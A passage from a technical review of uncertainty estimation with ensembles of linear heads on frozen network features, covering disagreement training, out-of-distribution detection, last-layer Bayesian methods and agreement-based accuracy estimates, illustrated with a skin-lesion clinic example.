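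Suppose every malignant lesion in the clinic's photos lay next to a ruler, and no benign one did. A head that relies on the lesion and a head that relies on the ruler would disagree on photos of benign moles next to rulers. They might not disagree on blurred training photos, because the rulers would still appear only with malignant lesions.

How much this matters also depends on the loss. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested both methods on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle. Pagliardini and colleagues' method worked best when the two cues conflicted in every unlabelled picture, and Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the cues conflicted in half of them. A method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from its best setting, and training more than two predictors did not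 help.

### Blurred satellite images

Anumasa and colleagues apply the idea to uncertainty on frozen features. They use two types of spiking neural network as backbones, a transformer (Spikformer) and a convolutional network (ResNet19). Units in a spiking network exchange discrete pulses over time instead of continuous numbers. The familiar data are EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes. After training each backbone, they freeze it and attach five two-layer heads. While training the heads, they blur each image with probability 0.3, and they compute the cross-entropy only on clean images and the disagreement only on blurred ones.

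They chose blur by measuring how much five separately trained Spikformers disagreed about altered EuroSAT images. The average mutual information was 0.023 on clean images, 0.033 after a 90-degree rotation, 0.252 with added noise and 0.288 with strong blur. They preferred blur to noise partly because it keeps the coarse layout of the scene. Selecting inputs this way requires an ensemble of whole networks, although training the heads does not.

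The unfamiliar data come from four sets. UCM and AID contain aerial photos. Global-Near and Global-Far come from the same satellites as EuroSAT, and only Global-Near has classes that overlap with EuroSAT's. The table gives the AUROC of the mutual information score.

| Ensemble | UCM | AID | Global-Near | Global-Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer: plain heads, 3 backbones | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.905 | 0.920 |
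| Spikformer: agree-disagree, 1 backbone | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.883 | 0.904 |
| Spikformer: agree-disagree, 2 backbones | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Spikformer: agree-disagree, 3 backbones | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| Spikformer: 5 whole networks | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.937 |
| ResNet19: plain heads, 3 backbones | 0.913 | 0.926 | 0.897 | 0.956 |
| ResNet19: agree-disagree, 1 backbone | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.934 |
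| ResNet19: agree-disagree, 2 backbones | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.899 | 0.954 |
| ResNet19: agree-disagree, 3 backbones | 0.927 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.961 |
| ResNet19: 5 whole networks | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.904 | 0.961 |

With three Spikformer backbones, agree-disagree training raised AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.03 on all four sets and overtook five whole networks. The ResNet19 gains were smaller (0.013 on UCM and less than 0.01 elsewhere) but enough to match the whole networks. Classification accuracy on EuroSAT barely changed. On UCM and AID, a single Spikformer backbone with agree-disagree heads beat three backbones with plain heads.

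The results are less favourable at a fixed threshold. Anumasa and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. With three Spikformer backbones, agree-disagree training lowered this rate on UCM from 33.8% to 25.8%, but five whole networks did better, at 22.4%. With ResNet19, it raised the rate on Global-Near from 36.0% to 39.5%, compared with 31.2% for whole networks. Going from one Spikformer backbone to three on UCM raised AUROC, but it also raised the rate from 21.9% to 25.8%.

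The extra backbones make the results harder to interpret. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) uses the chain rule to split an ensemble's mutual information into a part due to differences between backbones and a remainder. For fifteen heads on three backbones, the remainder is the average disagreement among heads that share a backbone. Plain heads that share a backbone could therefore all make the same predictions, and the ensemble could still score well because the three backbones differ.

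Neither the main tables nor the supplement has a plain-head result for a single backbone, so we don't know how much the new objective adds. The supplement varies the disagreement weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on single ResNet19 backbones. On UCM, with the ensemble's confidence as the score, the share of accepted unfamiliar images stays between about 37% and 41% and shows no clear trend. Without a run at weight zero, we can't tell whether a small weight is enough or the disagreement term hardly matters for ResNet19. The plain heads also trained on separately shuffled batches and the agree-disagree heads on shared ones, so the objective is not quite the only difference between them.

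*Controllable Diversity* also predicts that ensembles with shared features should be weak OOD detectors, because they lack disagreement between backbones. The results support this only in part, because single-backbone ensembles scored below five whole networks in all eight comparisons, but the gap on UCM was only 0.005 for Spikformer and 0.010 for ResNet19. One backbone's features must therefore retain at least some of the information that separates UCM from EuroSAT. A distance measured in the features of a single Spikformer, without an ensemble, scored 0.951 on UCM, though the same distance scored only 0.834 with ResNet19.

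### Disagreeing about hard training examples

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied the penalty of Pagliardini and colleagues to ImageNet without a separate set of inputs. The method makes ensemble members disagree about training photos that the ensemble currently gets wrong or that are difficult for the ensemble, and each photo's weight grows with the ensemble's loss on it. All five members share the frozen lower layers of one pretrained transformer and train only its last two layers.

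This assumes instead that difficult photos resemble unfamiliar ones. But difficulty can also be aleatoric. One of the photos that caused the most disagreement was labelled "cowboy hat", although "comic book" would have been an equally good answer.

To detect unfamiliar photos, Rubinstein and colleagues take the highest probability any member gives each class and add these up. The sum is 1 if all members give the same probabilities, however unsure they are, and 5 if five members are certain of five different classes. (They divide it by the number of classes, which doesn't affect rankings.) For members trained without the penalty, the score had an AUROC of 0.589 on OpenImages, a set of photos from other classes. The penalty raised it to 0.941, but a single network's confidence, a much simpler detector, scored 0.909.

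Training two layers instead of one raised AUROC from 0.928 to 0.941 on OpenImages and from 0.964 to 0.977 on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photos. Rubinstein and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that cross-entropy is convex for a single linear layer, which makes members harder to push apart. But the disagreement penalty is not convex, so the full training problem isn't either. Another possible reason is that the two-layer version starts from features one layer lower in the network, which may retain more information about unfamiliar photos.

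The choice of score mattered far more than the number of layers. On the same kind of ensemble, mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, had an AUROC of only 0.576 on OpenImages and 0.586 on iNaturalist. A user who relied on it would have concluded that the ensemble was nearly worthless. The difference between the two scores is hard to explain, since both are lowest when all members agree.

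The best detectors also lost accuracy. The ensemble that scored 0.941 on OpenImages classified 82.9% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 85.5% without the penalty. The ensemble best at detecting corrupted photos classified only 1.0% correctly. Its five members gave five different answers to almost every photo, familiar or not, and it detected corruption only because the score was slightly higher on corrupted photos.

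### Do the heads only recognise the chosen inputs?

Heads trained to disagree about blurred images may simply learn to detect blur. In the three-feature example, if blurring always adds the same second feature, the heads can fully satisfy the objective by giving that feature different weights, and nothing then makes them disagree about carpet. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to produce diverse rules when telling the two sets of inputs apart is easier than learning to use different cues.

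Steger and colleagues ran the most useful test, because they varied the chosen inputs while keeping the same frozen backbone. They trained ten linear heads on a CIFAR-100 classifier and measured how well mutual information detected several kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Inputs the heads must disagree about | Small photos (TinyImageNet) | Scenes | Textures | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain heads) | 0.825 | 0.788 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
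| TinyImageNet photos | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.904 | 0.943 |
| Textures | 0.793 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Training photos with shuffled patches | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.902 | 0.861 |

Training the heads to disagree on TinyImageNet made almost no difference to detection of TinyImageNet, but it clearly improved detection of textures and house numbers. If the heads had only learned to recognise the chosen inputs, the gain should have been largest on TinyImageNet. The results of training on textures look more like what that objection predicts. AUROC rose most on textures and fell on both sets of everyday photos, although it also rose on house numbers.

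Shuffled patches are the closest relative of blur in these experiments, because they also come from altering the training photos. Their benefit didn't carry over to another backbone. On a CIFAR-10 network, the same kind of shuffling lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 0.926 to 0.779. Steger and colleagues conclude that the method won't help if the chosen inputs fail to cover what the model meets in use. (Using unaltered training photos, as the covariance penalty of Gillis and Spadon does, was worse still, with scores near or below guessing on both backbones.)

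A stronger control is to train a detector on the chosen inputs and test whether disagreement beats it. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) made this comparison with whole networks in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. They start with a batch of unlabelled photos, half of them from new classes, and give the whole batch one arbitrary label, a different one for each ensemble member. Each member then trains on the real and arbitrary labels together. For familiar photos in the batch, the arbitrary label usually conflicts with the correct labels of many similar photos, so the network learns it late. Stopping training early therefore leaves the members disagreeing mostly about the new classes. Without early stopping, they also disagree about familiar photos and raise many false alarms.

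With five CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and the other five as new, this disagreement had an AUROC of 0.89. A classifier trained to separate the labelled photos from the unlabelled batch scored 0.85, and an ordinary ensemble scored 0.80. With CIFAR-100 split the same way, the scores were 0.81, 0.66 and 0.78, in the same order. Disagreement evidently does more than identify which set a photo came from. But the batch contained examples of the new classes that the ensemble later had to detect. The clinic would not have that advantage with its first carpet.

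The evidence on Anumasa and colleagues' blurred images is indirect. The Global sets come from the same satellites as EuroSAT, yet the Spikformer gains were nearly as large on them as on aerial photos, so a difference in sharpness between cameras probably doesn't explain the gains. No one has compared these heads with a simple blur detector on the same frozen features. The clinic could do so by training just one extra head to tell clean photos from blurred ones and checking whether it flags the carpet as well as the ensemble does.

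Later work has mostly changed where the chosen inputs come from. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) places them near the edge of the training data and pushes each member away from a single reference model, which is meant to make disagreement spread outwards. With linear heads, it spreads only along the directions those inputs cover. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the heads of Steger and colleagues as an option for pretrained networks that needs little compute, again with auxiliary or altered images as the chosen inputs.

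*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to stay correct on familiar data while disagreeing on the new data being tested, which avoids guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. If the classifiers can disagree much more easily on the new data than on fresh familiar data, the new data have probably shifted in a way that matters. The clinic could use this to check a month's photos from a new camera, but it would have to train new heads for every batch.

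## Comparisons with exact last-layer formulas and with whole-network ensembles

Training several heads may be unnecessary. For linear heads with squared error, an exact formula gives the variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), which ten anchored heads with target noise can only estimate. Heads are worth training only if they take less computation than the formula or give better results. Both methods depend on a new input only through its frozen features, a limitation that whole-network ensembles can avoid.

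### The formulas

A Bayesian last layer treats all of a network's earlier weights as fixed and applies Bayesian linear regression to the features they produce. With squared error, this gives exactly the Σ above.

For classifiers, the usual substitute is the last-layer Laplace approximation. With an added scaling factor α, its covariance is

Σ = α²(H + η²I)⁻¹.

H is again the curvature of the training loss, and η² acts as the precision of the prior. Users can choose α on held-out data so that squared errors match predicted variances on average. This can correct the size of the uncertainty but not its ranking of inputs.

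### Is an ensemble just a sampled formula?

*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* examines whether an ensemble of linear heads is just a Monte Carlo approximation to an exact last-layer formula, which it would approach as the number of heads grew. The study's networks predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, as a fast substitute for quantum-mechanical calculations. The ensemble method is DPOSE (direct propagation of shallow ensembles). The formula is LLPR (last-layer prediction rigidity), a last-layer Laplace approximation for a single network already trained on squared error.

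DPOSE trains the heads and the backbone together, so its features are not frozen. The heads also share one loss, which for each training example is

½[Δ²/s² + ln(2πs²)],

where Δ is the error of their average prediction and s² is the variance of their predictions. For a given error, the loss is lowest when s² = Δ². Training therefore pushes the heads to disagree by as much as their average is wrong.

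This makes the disagreement depend on the labels, unlike the exact Bayesian variance. If nine photos have the same features, and five are labelled 100 and four −100, the exact Bayesian variance is still 0.1, but linear heads that minimise the DPOSE loss would have a variance of about 9,900. Ninety more photos with the same mix of labels would not reduce the heads' variance. DPOSE estimates the size of errors from any cause, so it can fail the data test by design. This matters less for atoms, where the labels come from calculations and contain little random noise.

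The study scores each method by relative log-likelihood. Giving every structure the same uncertainty, equal to the typical error on the test set, scores 0%. Giving each structure an uncertainty equal to the actual size of its error scores 100%. A negative score means the method did worse than the constant uncertainty. If all structures were equally hard to predict, even a perfect variance would score 0%, so a low score doesn't always mean the method is bad. The table gives the scores for energies, averaged over three random seeds. All methods used the α correction.

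| Material | LLPR formula, frozen features | Heads fine-tuned, frozen features | Heads and features fine-tuned | DPOSE from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small peptide | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Water | 22.5 | 28.6 | 34.9 | 49.8 |
| Barium titanate | 41.5 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 73.8 |
| Ionic liquid | −77.5 | −137.6 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Amorphous carbon | −16.4 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 31.7 |

DPOSE trained from scratch beat the LLPR formula on all five materials, so it isn't just a sampled version of that formula. But it made force predictions less accurate on two of them, raising the average force error by 60% for the peptide and doubling it for barium titanate.

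The second column of scores is more relevant to a frozen backbone, because it covers heads trained with the features fixed. These heads start as random samples from the LLPR posterior and then train on the DPOSE loss. They scored better than the formula on three materials and worse on the other two. Much of DPOSE's advantage therefore seems to come from learning different features, which the clinic can't do.

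The study also trained linear heads on overlapping subsets of the data, with a frozen backbone and no anchors. These heads, which resemble the clinic's, did even worse. They had positive scores on some materials but scored lower than samples from the formula, and fine-tuning them on the DPOSE loss hardly helped. Earlier work had more success with this approach, possibly because it used multilayer heads or a better backbone.

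The force predictions are better evidence that trained heads can improve on a formula. On the ionic liquid, LLPR was overconfident about boron and fluorine atoms but not about the others. LLPR uses one covariance matrix for all atoms, based on the total curvature of the loss, and the curvature for fluorine looks quite different from the total. Fine-tuning heads on the same frozen features, with a loss that included the forces, removed this pattern. Applying LLPR to features from a DPOSE network improved the scores but did not remove the pattern.

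### Reasons to train heads anyway

Heads need much less memory than the full Laplace covariance when there are many classes. A classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about 2 million weights in its last layer, so the full covariance has about 4 trillion entries and takes up about 17 terabytes. Ten heads take up about 80 megabytes. Common shortcuts store only a simplified version of the matrix, but Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, say that these shortcuts hurt performance. They instead train an ensemble of linear heads to sample from the posterior. The clinic has only two classes, so its full matrix would take up about 17 megabytes.

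Heads also make it easy to carry uncertainty into further calculations. Suppose the clinic wants to estimate the greatest thickness among 50 lesions. The maximum of each head's 50 predictions is one estimate, and the spread of the ten estimates measures the uncertainty. The separate variances for each lesion would not be enough, because a head that overestimates one lesion will tend to overestimate similar ones. The formula also supplies the covariance between two lesions, φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x′), but the simplest way to get the uncertainty in the maximum from it is to draw random weights from the posterior and treat each draw as a head.

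*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* mentions a use of this kind, in which researchers propagated the disagreement of DPOSE heads to a predicted melting point. Sampling can also take less compute than the exact formula. For force uncertainties, LLPR needs one backward pass through the network per feature, whereas 32 sampled heads need only 32 passes.

Another argument for heads is that their predictions needn't follow the normal distribution that the Laplace approximation assumes, but this doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. For example, with nine photos at (1, 0), all labelled benign, and a prior variance of 1, the exact posterior probability that the first weight is negative is about 0.44%. A negative weight would make such a lesion more likely malignant than benign. The Laplace approximation gives 0.91%, which is proportionally closer than the 0.15% from anchored heads with normal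 target noise or the roughly three in a million from anchored heads without it.

### Two images with one feature vector

Feature collapse affects the exact formula as much as the heads. Suppose a backbone outputs only two numbers, for how brown and how mottled an image is. If a mole and a patterned carpet both come out as (0.6, 0.3), the heads disagree equally about the two, and the formula gives both the same variance. If the training set contains many moles with these features, the heads will disagree little about the carpet, and the formula will give it a low variance.

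Kirsch credits the idea of feature collapse to van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020). Training a backbone only to predict labels doesn't reward it for preserving differences between inputs that don't affect the labels. An ensemble of whole networks can still work if its members discard different details. A second backbone might encode texture and map the carpet to (0.6, 0.9), where the prediction depends on weights the mole photos didn't constrain.

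The ionic liquid in the DPOSE study is probably a real case of this. The network's energy predictions for some very low-density structures were wrong by more than 50 meV per atom, yet LLPR gave these structures the same low uncertainty as ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the heads made the score worse, while fine-tuning the backbone as well raised it to 65.6%. The study concludes that the original backbone had made the unusual structures practically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. This evidence is indirect, because one way of training the heads could fail even if the features weren't identical.

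Collapse can also be partial. Suppose the nine training photos and a new mole are all at (1, 0), and the carpet is at (1, 0.01). With a noise and prior variance of 1, the Bayesian variance is 0.1 for the mole and 0.1001 for the carpet. The exact formula always ranks the carpet as more uncertain, but ten anchored heads with target noise would do so only about 52% of the time, because the difference is tiny compared with their sampling error. Real moles would differ from each other by more than 0.01, though, so the exact formula would not reliably distinguish the carpet from them either.

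### How much does the last layer leave out?

Limited training data leaves all of a network's weights uncertain, but last-layer methods account only for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that these methods therefore understate epistemic uncertainty.

One approach treats the trained network as a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to its weights. The gradients for the last layer are the frozen features φ(x), and those for the earlier layers form a much longer vector ψ(x), with one entry per weight. Bayesian regression on both vectors would account for uncertainty in the whole network, at least near the trained weights, but it requires a great deal of computation on large datasets.

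Their method, Rich-BLL, assumes that ψ(x) is roughly a linear function of the last-layer features, Aφ(x), and finds the matrix A by least squares on the training data. The variance becomes

φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹φ(x).

Rich-BLL is the ordinary Bayesian last layer with a prior covariance of I + AᵀA instead of I. A wider prior can't reduce the variance, so Rich-BLL's uncertainty is never lower than the ordinary version's (Theorem 3.3 of the Rich-BLL paper).

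Suppose AᵀA adds 3 to a prior variance of 1 in some direction, and the noise variance is 1. If the squared training features along that direction add up to 9, the posterior variance rises only from 0.1 to 0.108. If they add up to 0.1, it rises from 0.91 to 2.86. The correction therefore mostly affects directions with little data. Anchored heads could reproduce the correction if they drew their anchors from the wider prior, used the matching penalty and were trained with target noise.

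On five small regression datasets, Rich-BLL fitted held-out data better than the ordinary Bayesian last layer on all five and better than a whole-network ensemble on two. When networks trained on red wines were tested on detecting white ones, AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.96. In a decision task that requires exploration, Rich-BLL reduced the reward lost to poor choices by 51% to 61%.

The gains on images were smaller. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 for CIFAR-100 photos, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. These results come from a faster version of the method that uses a random subset of the training data.

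Rich-BLL can't undo feature collapse, because it replaces the gradients ψ(x) with Aφ(x), which is the same for a mole and a carpet that share the same φ(x). The gradients themselves might differ between the two, since they depend on the earlier layers. The method as published also needs at least as many training examples as features, so the clinic would have to modify it for its 900 photos and 2,048 features.

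Wilson and colleagues cite this paper's claim about earlier layers but reach the opposite conclusion. They compared last-layer regression with regression on the gradients of all the weights, without the shortcut through A. The last-layer version fitted held-out data better on seven of nine regression datasets, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On four image datasets, neither version was consistently better.

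In another test, GPT-2, a small language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The variance of its predictions separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.842 when computed over all the weights and 0.823 when computed over only the last layer, a difference within the variation between runs. The full version took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes for the last-layer version.

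Their theory covers networks with random weights and predicts that the last layer does worse only when training examples far outnumber features. ImageNet is such a case, with 1.28 million photos for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. In their experiments, however, this disadvantage disappeared once the networks were trained.

The two papers contradict each other only partly. Rich-BLL mainly increases the size of the uncertainty, which matters for fitting held-out data and for exploration, while AUROC depends only on the ranking. But this explains only part of the difference, because the result on wines is about ranking and both papers measured fit on regression data. Wilson and colleagues also train their linear heads without a penalty, which may matter because the random differences then remain only where there is too little data or too few training steps.

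Wilson and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Their comparison can't quite establish this, because both versions describe small changes to a single trained network, and neither shows what would happen if the network had learned different features. In their image experiments, ensembles of separately trained networks did best, although the researchers lacked the resources to include one on ImageNet.

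### Letting each member change the features

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between one frozen backbone and several whole networks. It keeps the pretrained weights of a transformer fixed but gives each ensemble member its own small correction to them, so the members can compute different features from the same image. Where the original network multiplies by a weight matrix W, member i multiplies by W + BᵢAᵢ. Bᵢ and Aᵢ are thin matrices, so their product has low rank and adds few parameters.

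One baseline is a set of 16 linear heads on the unmodified backbone that differ only in their random starting weights. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. Log-loss penalises low probabilities for the correct class, so a lower log-loss is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 linear heads, frozen backbone | 73.4% | 0.093 | 0.978 |
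| One fully fine-tuned network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 |
| One network with a low-rank correction | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 |
| 16 fully fine-tuned networks | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 |
| 16 low-rank corrections | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 |

The 16 corrections beat the 16 heads by 9.1 percentage points in accuracy, but a single correction accounts for 6.2 of those points and for nearly four fifths of the improvement in log-loss. Most of the gap therefore comes from adapting the features to the task, which has nothing to do with disagreement. Mühlematter and colleagues think the heads probably converge to similar solutions, but none of the scores in the table measures how much the heads disagree. Their test on unfamiliar images leaves out the heads and uses the ensemble's confidence as the score.

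On a task close to the clinic's, with about 10,000 photos of skin lesions, members with low-rank corrections disagreed more often about a lesion's class than fully fine-tuned networks did. The fine-tuned networks all started from the same pretrained weights and stayed close to them, so they were less varied than networks trained from scratch might have been. The ensemble with low-rank corrections was also more accurate (88.0% against 85.8%) and had a lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.105). The accuracies may be too high for new patients, because photos of the same lesion could appear in both the training and test sets.

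The clinic could try this approach, but it could no longer compute the features once and store them. It would have to run every photo through the backbone 16 times, once for each member. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble still needed only about one-fourteenth as many parameters as 16 whole networks.

### Do larger models disagree less?

Disagreement may also collapse in ensembles of whole networks. When Kirsch averaged the predictions of networks in groups, the averages agreed more as the groups grew, because the average of M independent networks has 1/M of the variance of a single network. The networks within each group still disagreed.

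In a small regression example with four training points and groups of up to 64 networks, this happened even far from the data. For 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers slowly fell as the groups grew from one network to twelve. There were only two groups of twelve, so the estimate at that size was noisier, which could account for some of the drop.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network already works like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less as the networks grew wider. This would explain why mutual information shrank in Kirsch's wider networks for handwritten digits.

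To look for the hidden members, Kirsch searched one wide network for ten subnetworks that each classified the digits well. Together they had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks. But the search rewarded subnetworks for using different weights, which may have created some of their diversity. Kirsch says the experiments fit the hypothesis but do not prove it.

Kirsch also suggests that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function and so would not disagree, but this would be true only if they also started from the same function. The variance that Wilson and colleagues derive for linearised networks stays above zero away from the training data, because each sample keeps part of its random initial function.

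The hypothesis hardly applies to linear heads. They have no hidden units to average over, and the convex loss is enough to explain any agreement among plain ones. The designer chooses the prior variance of anchored heads, so a wider backbone shrinks their disagreement only if it changes the length or direction of the feature vectors. Plain heads with very wide hidden layers are the most likely to behave as Kirsch describes.

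Averaging inside the backbone is a greater concern. The final features of a ResNet-50 are averages over a 7 × 7 grid of image locations. Suppose a feature equals 1 at every location in a photo of a mole, but in a photo of a carpet it equals 2 at 24 locations, 0 at another 24 and 1 at the last. Both photos average to 1, so the backbone's final step removes the difference and no head can tell them apart by this feature.

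Kirsch removed this step from several pretrained image networks and treated the predictions at different locations as an ensemble. On ImageNet photos, disagreement between locations was often a better guide to which predictions to reject than the original network's uncertainty. But the results were mixed, and correcting the original network's overconfidence removed much of the advantage. Storing the features from all 49 locations would take the clinic about 360 megabytes. The clinic would first have to check the result on ordinary photos, because a mole surrounded by plain skin also looks different from one location to the next.

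## Does disagreement predict errors under distribution shift

Suppose the clinic buys a new camera whose photos look different from the 900 that the heads trained on. The clinic may want to know what share of the new predictions are correct, or which ones are wrong. Knowing that 80% are correct doesn't identify the mistakes. Even a score that ranks every mistake above every correct prediction leaves the number of mistakes unknown. There is better evidence that head disagreement predicts accuracy on a whole dataset than that it identifies errors on single inputs.

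### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The agreement of two heads is the share of inputs for which they predict the same class. Measuring it takes no labels, so the clinic could do it on the first day with the new camera. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) uses agreement to estimate the accuracy of heads on frozen features.

Their method relies on a regularity that Baek and colleagues reported in 2022. For many kinds of shift, a plot of shifted accuracy against familiar accuracy for many models gives a straight line, once both axes have been transformed. The agreement between pairs of models often falls on the same line, a pattern called agreement-on-the-line:

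Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. It turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The second equation uses no labels, so a and b can be estimated from it and used in the first.

Suppose one pair of heads agrees on 90% of familiar photos and 75% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. The probit values are 1.28 and 0.67 for the first pair, and 0.84 and 0.39 for the second. The line through these two points has slope a = 0.66 and intercept b = −0.17. A head with 92% accuracy on familiar photos has a probit value of 1.41. The line maps this to 0.76, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of about 77.5% on shifted photos.

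A second version of the method also uses how far each pair lies from the line. For two heads, it estimates the average probit of their shifted accuracies as

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) + a · (average Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement)).

If both heads in the first pair are 92% accurate on familiar photos, the estimate is again 77.5%. If they had agreed on only 73% of shifted photos, with the same slope, the estimate would drop to 75.6%.

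### Random starts gave the best estimates

Saxena and colleagues tested whether this works when all the models are linear heads on one backbone. Their main backbone was CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They varied one source of randomness at a time: the heads' starting weights, the order of the training data, or the 10% subset of the data that each head trained on. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates as a percentage of the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 70%, an error of 14.64% is about 10 percentage points.

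| Frozen backbone and shift | Random starts | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: CIFAR-10 to corrupted photos (CIFAR10C) | 14.64% | 37.01% | 35.85% |
| CLIP: artworks to other styles | 14.09% | 20.67% | 120.85% |
| CLIP: clip art to other styles | 12.23% | 28.45% | 78.49% |
| CLIP: product photos to other styles | 13.63% | 110.45% | 92.97% |
| GPT-2 Medium: one set of sentence pairs to another | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
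| OPT-125M: one set of sentence pairs to another | 5.4% | 12.4% | 8.6% |

Random starting weights were the most useful source of disagreement in every row except one, where data subsets did slightly better. This counts against the view that random starting weights only contaminate the disagreement. The CLIP heads that differed in data order or data subset agreed almost as much on shifted photos as on familiar ones, although their accuracy fell. Their agreement line was therefore too close to the diagonal, which made the heads look more robust than they were.

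The theory for linear heads suggests why. Gradient descent doesn't change the weights in feature directions absent from the training data, so heads differ there only as much as their starting weights did, whatever order or subset of the data they train on. CIFAR-10 has enough photos to cover every CLIP feature direction to some extent, but differences in starting weights fade slowly in poorly covered directions, and predictions on shifted photos probably depend more on those directions.

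This explains why agreement falls on shifted data, but not why it should fall by the same amount as accuracy. Larger starting weights would leave more disagreement in directions the training data barely covers, so the match ought to depend on the scale of those weights. Saxena and colleagues found the pattern held across learning rates and batch sizes, but offer no theory for why random starts matter.

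The experiments used heads trained for different numbers of epochs, because heads with nearly equal accuracy would give points too close together to fit a line. Longer training raises accuracy, but it also raises agreement by reducing the starting noise, so part of the shared trend may simply reflect training time. This can't account for the advantage of random starts, since training length varied in all three groups. The clinic's ten heads, all trained for the same time, would not be enough to apply the method, so the clinic would have to save heads at several stages of training. The method doesn't seem to need many labels, since with random starts it also worked for CLIP heads trained on ten photos per class.

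Networks trained from scratch are less sensitive to the source of randomness. When Saxena and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, all three sources produced agreement-on-the-line.

### What theory says about the line

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves when such lines exist in a simplified setting. Each model computes random features of its input and fits only the output weights, using squared error. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and varying the number of features gives the different points on the line.

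When two models have different random features, more features than training examples, and no ridge penalty, their disagreement on shifted data is an exact linear function of their disagreement on in-distribution data. A ridge penalty makes the relation approximate. If the models share their features and differ only in their training samples, there is no such linear relation.

Heads trained on separate samples with one backbone resemble this last case, so the theorem fits the poor results from data subsets. It doesn't cover the good results from random starts. In this setting, the features and the training sample alone determine the fitted weights, so the starting weights have no effect.

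In the theory, the lines for disagreement and prediction error have the same slope, but their intercepts can differ, so estimates of error based on the disagreement line can be biased. For example, if both slopes are 2, the intercept for disagreement is 0 and the intercept for error is 0.1, these estimates will be 0.1 too low, however many unlabelled inputs we collect.

### Where the estimates fail

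If the agreement points don't form a line, the accuracy points probably don't either, and the agreement-on-the-line estimate shouldn't be trusted. Saxena and colleagues therefore excluded from their main comparison every shift whose agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. (R² measures how closely the points follow the line, with 1 meaning exactly.) This is fair, because a user could apply the same rule without labels, but it removes some of the hardest shifts. On CIFAR10C, the four excluded corruptions had errors between 37% and 66% and accounted for about 70% of the total error. Excluding them lowers the average from 14.64% to 5.44%.

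Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, was also excluded. The task is to recognise tumours in images from a new hospital. The linear fit for the CLIP heads' agreement had an R² of only 0.59. The simpler version of the method was still off by just 6.4%, but without a strong linear relationship there was no reason to expect an error that small.

The check can fail. In experiments by Lee, Moniri and colleagues with random features computed from the pixels, disagreement on Camelyon17 followed a line, but prediction error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in how labels relate to images. Disagreement doesn't depend on the new labels, so such a change doesn't affect it.

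A simpler method takes raw agreement as the estimate of accuracy, so heads that agree on 75% of photos are assumed to be 75% accurate. This was much worse than agreement-on-the-line on almost every shift. On satellite images from new times and regions, its error was 141%, compared with 14% for the pairwise version of agreement-on-the-line. Heads on shared features make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement overstates their accuracy, though the drop in agreement from familiar to shifted data may still be informative.

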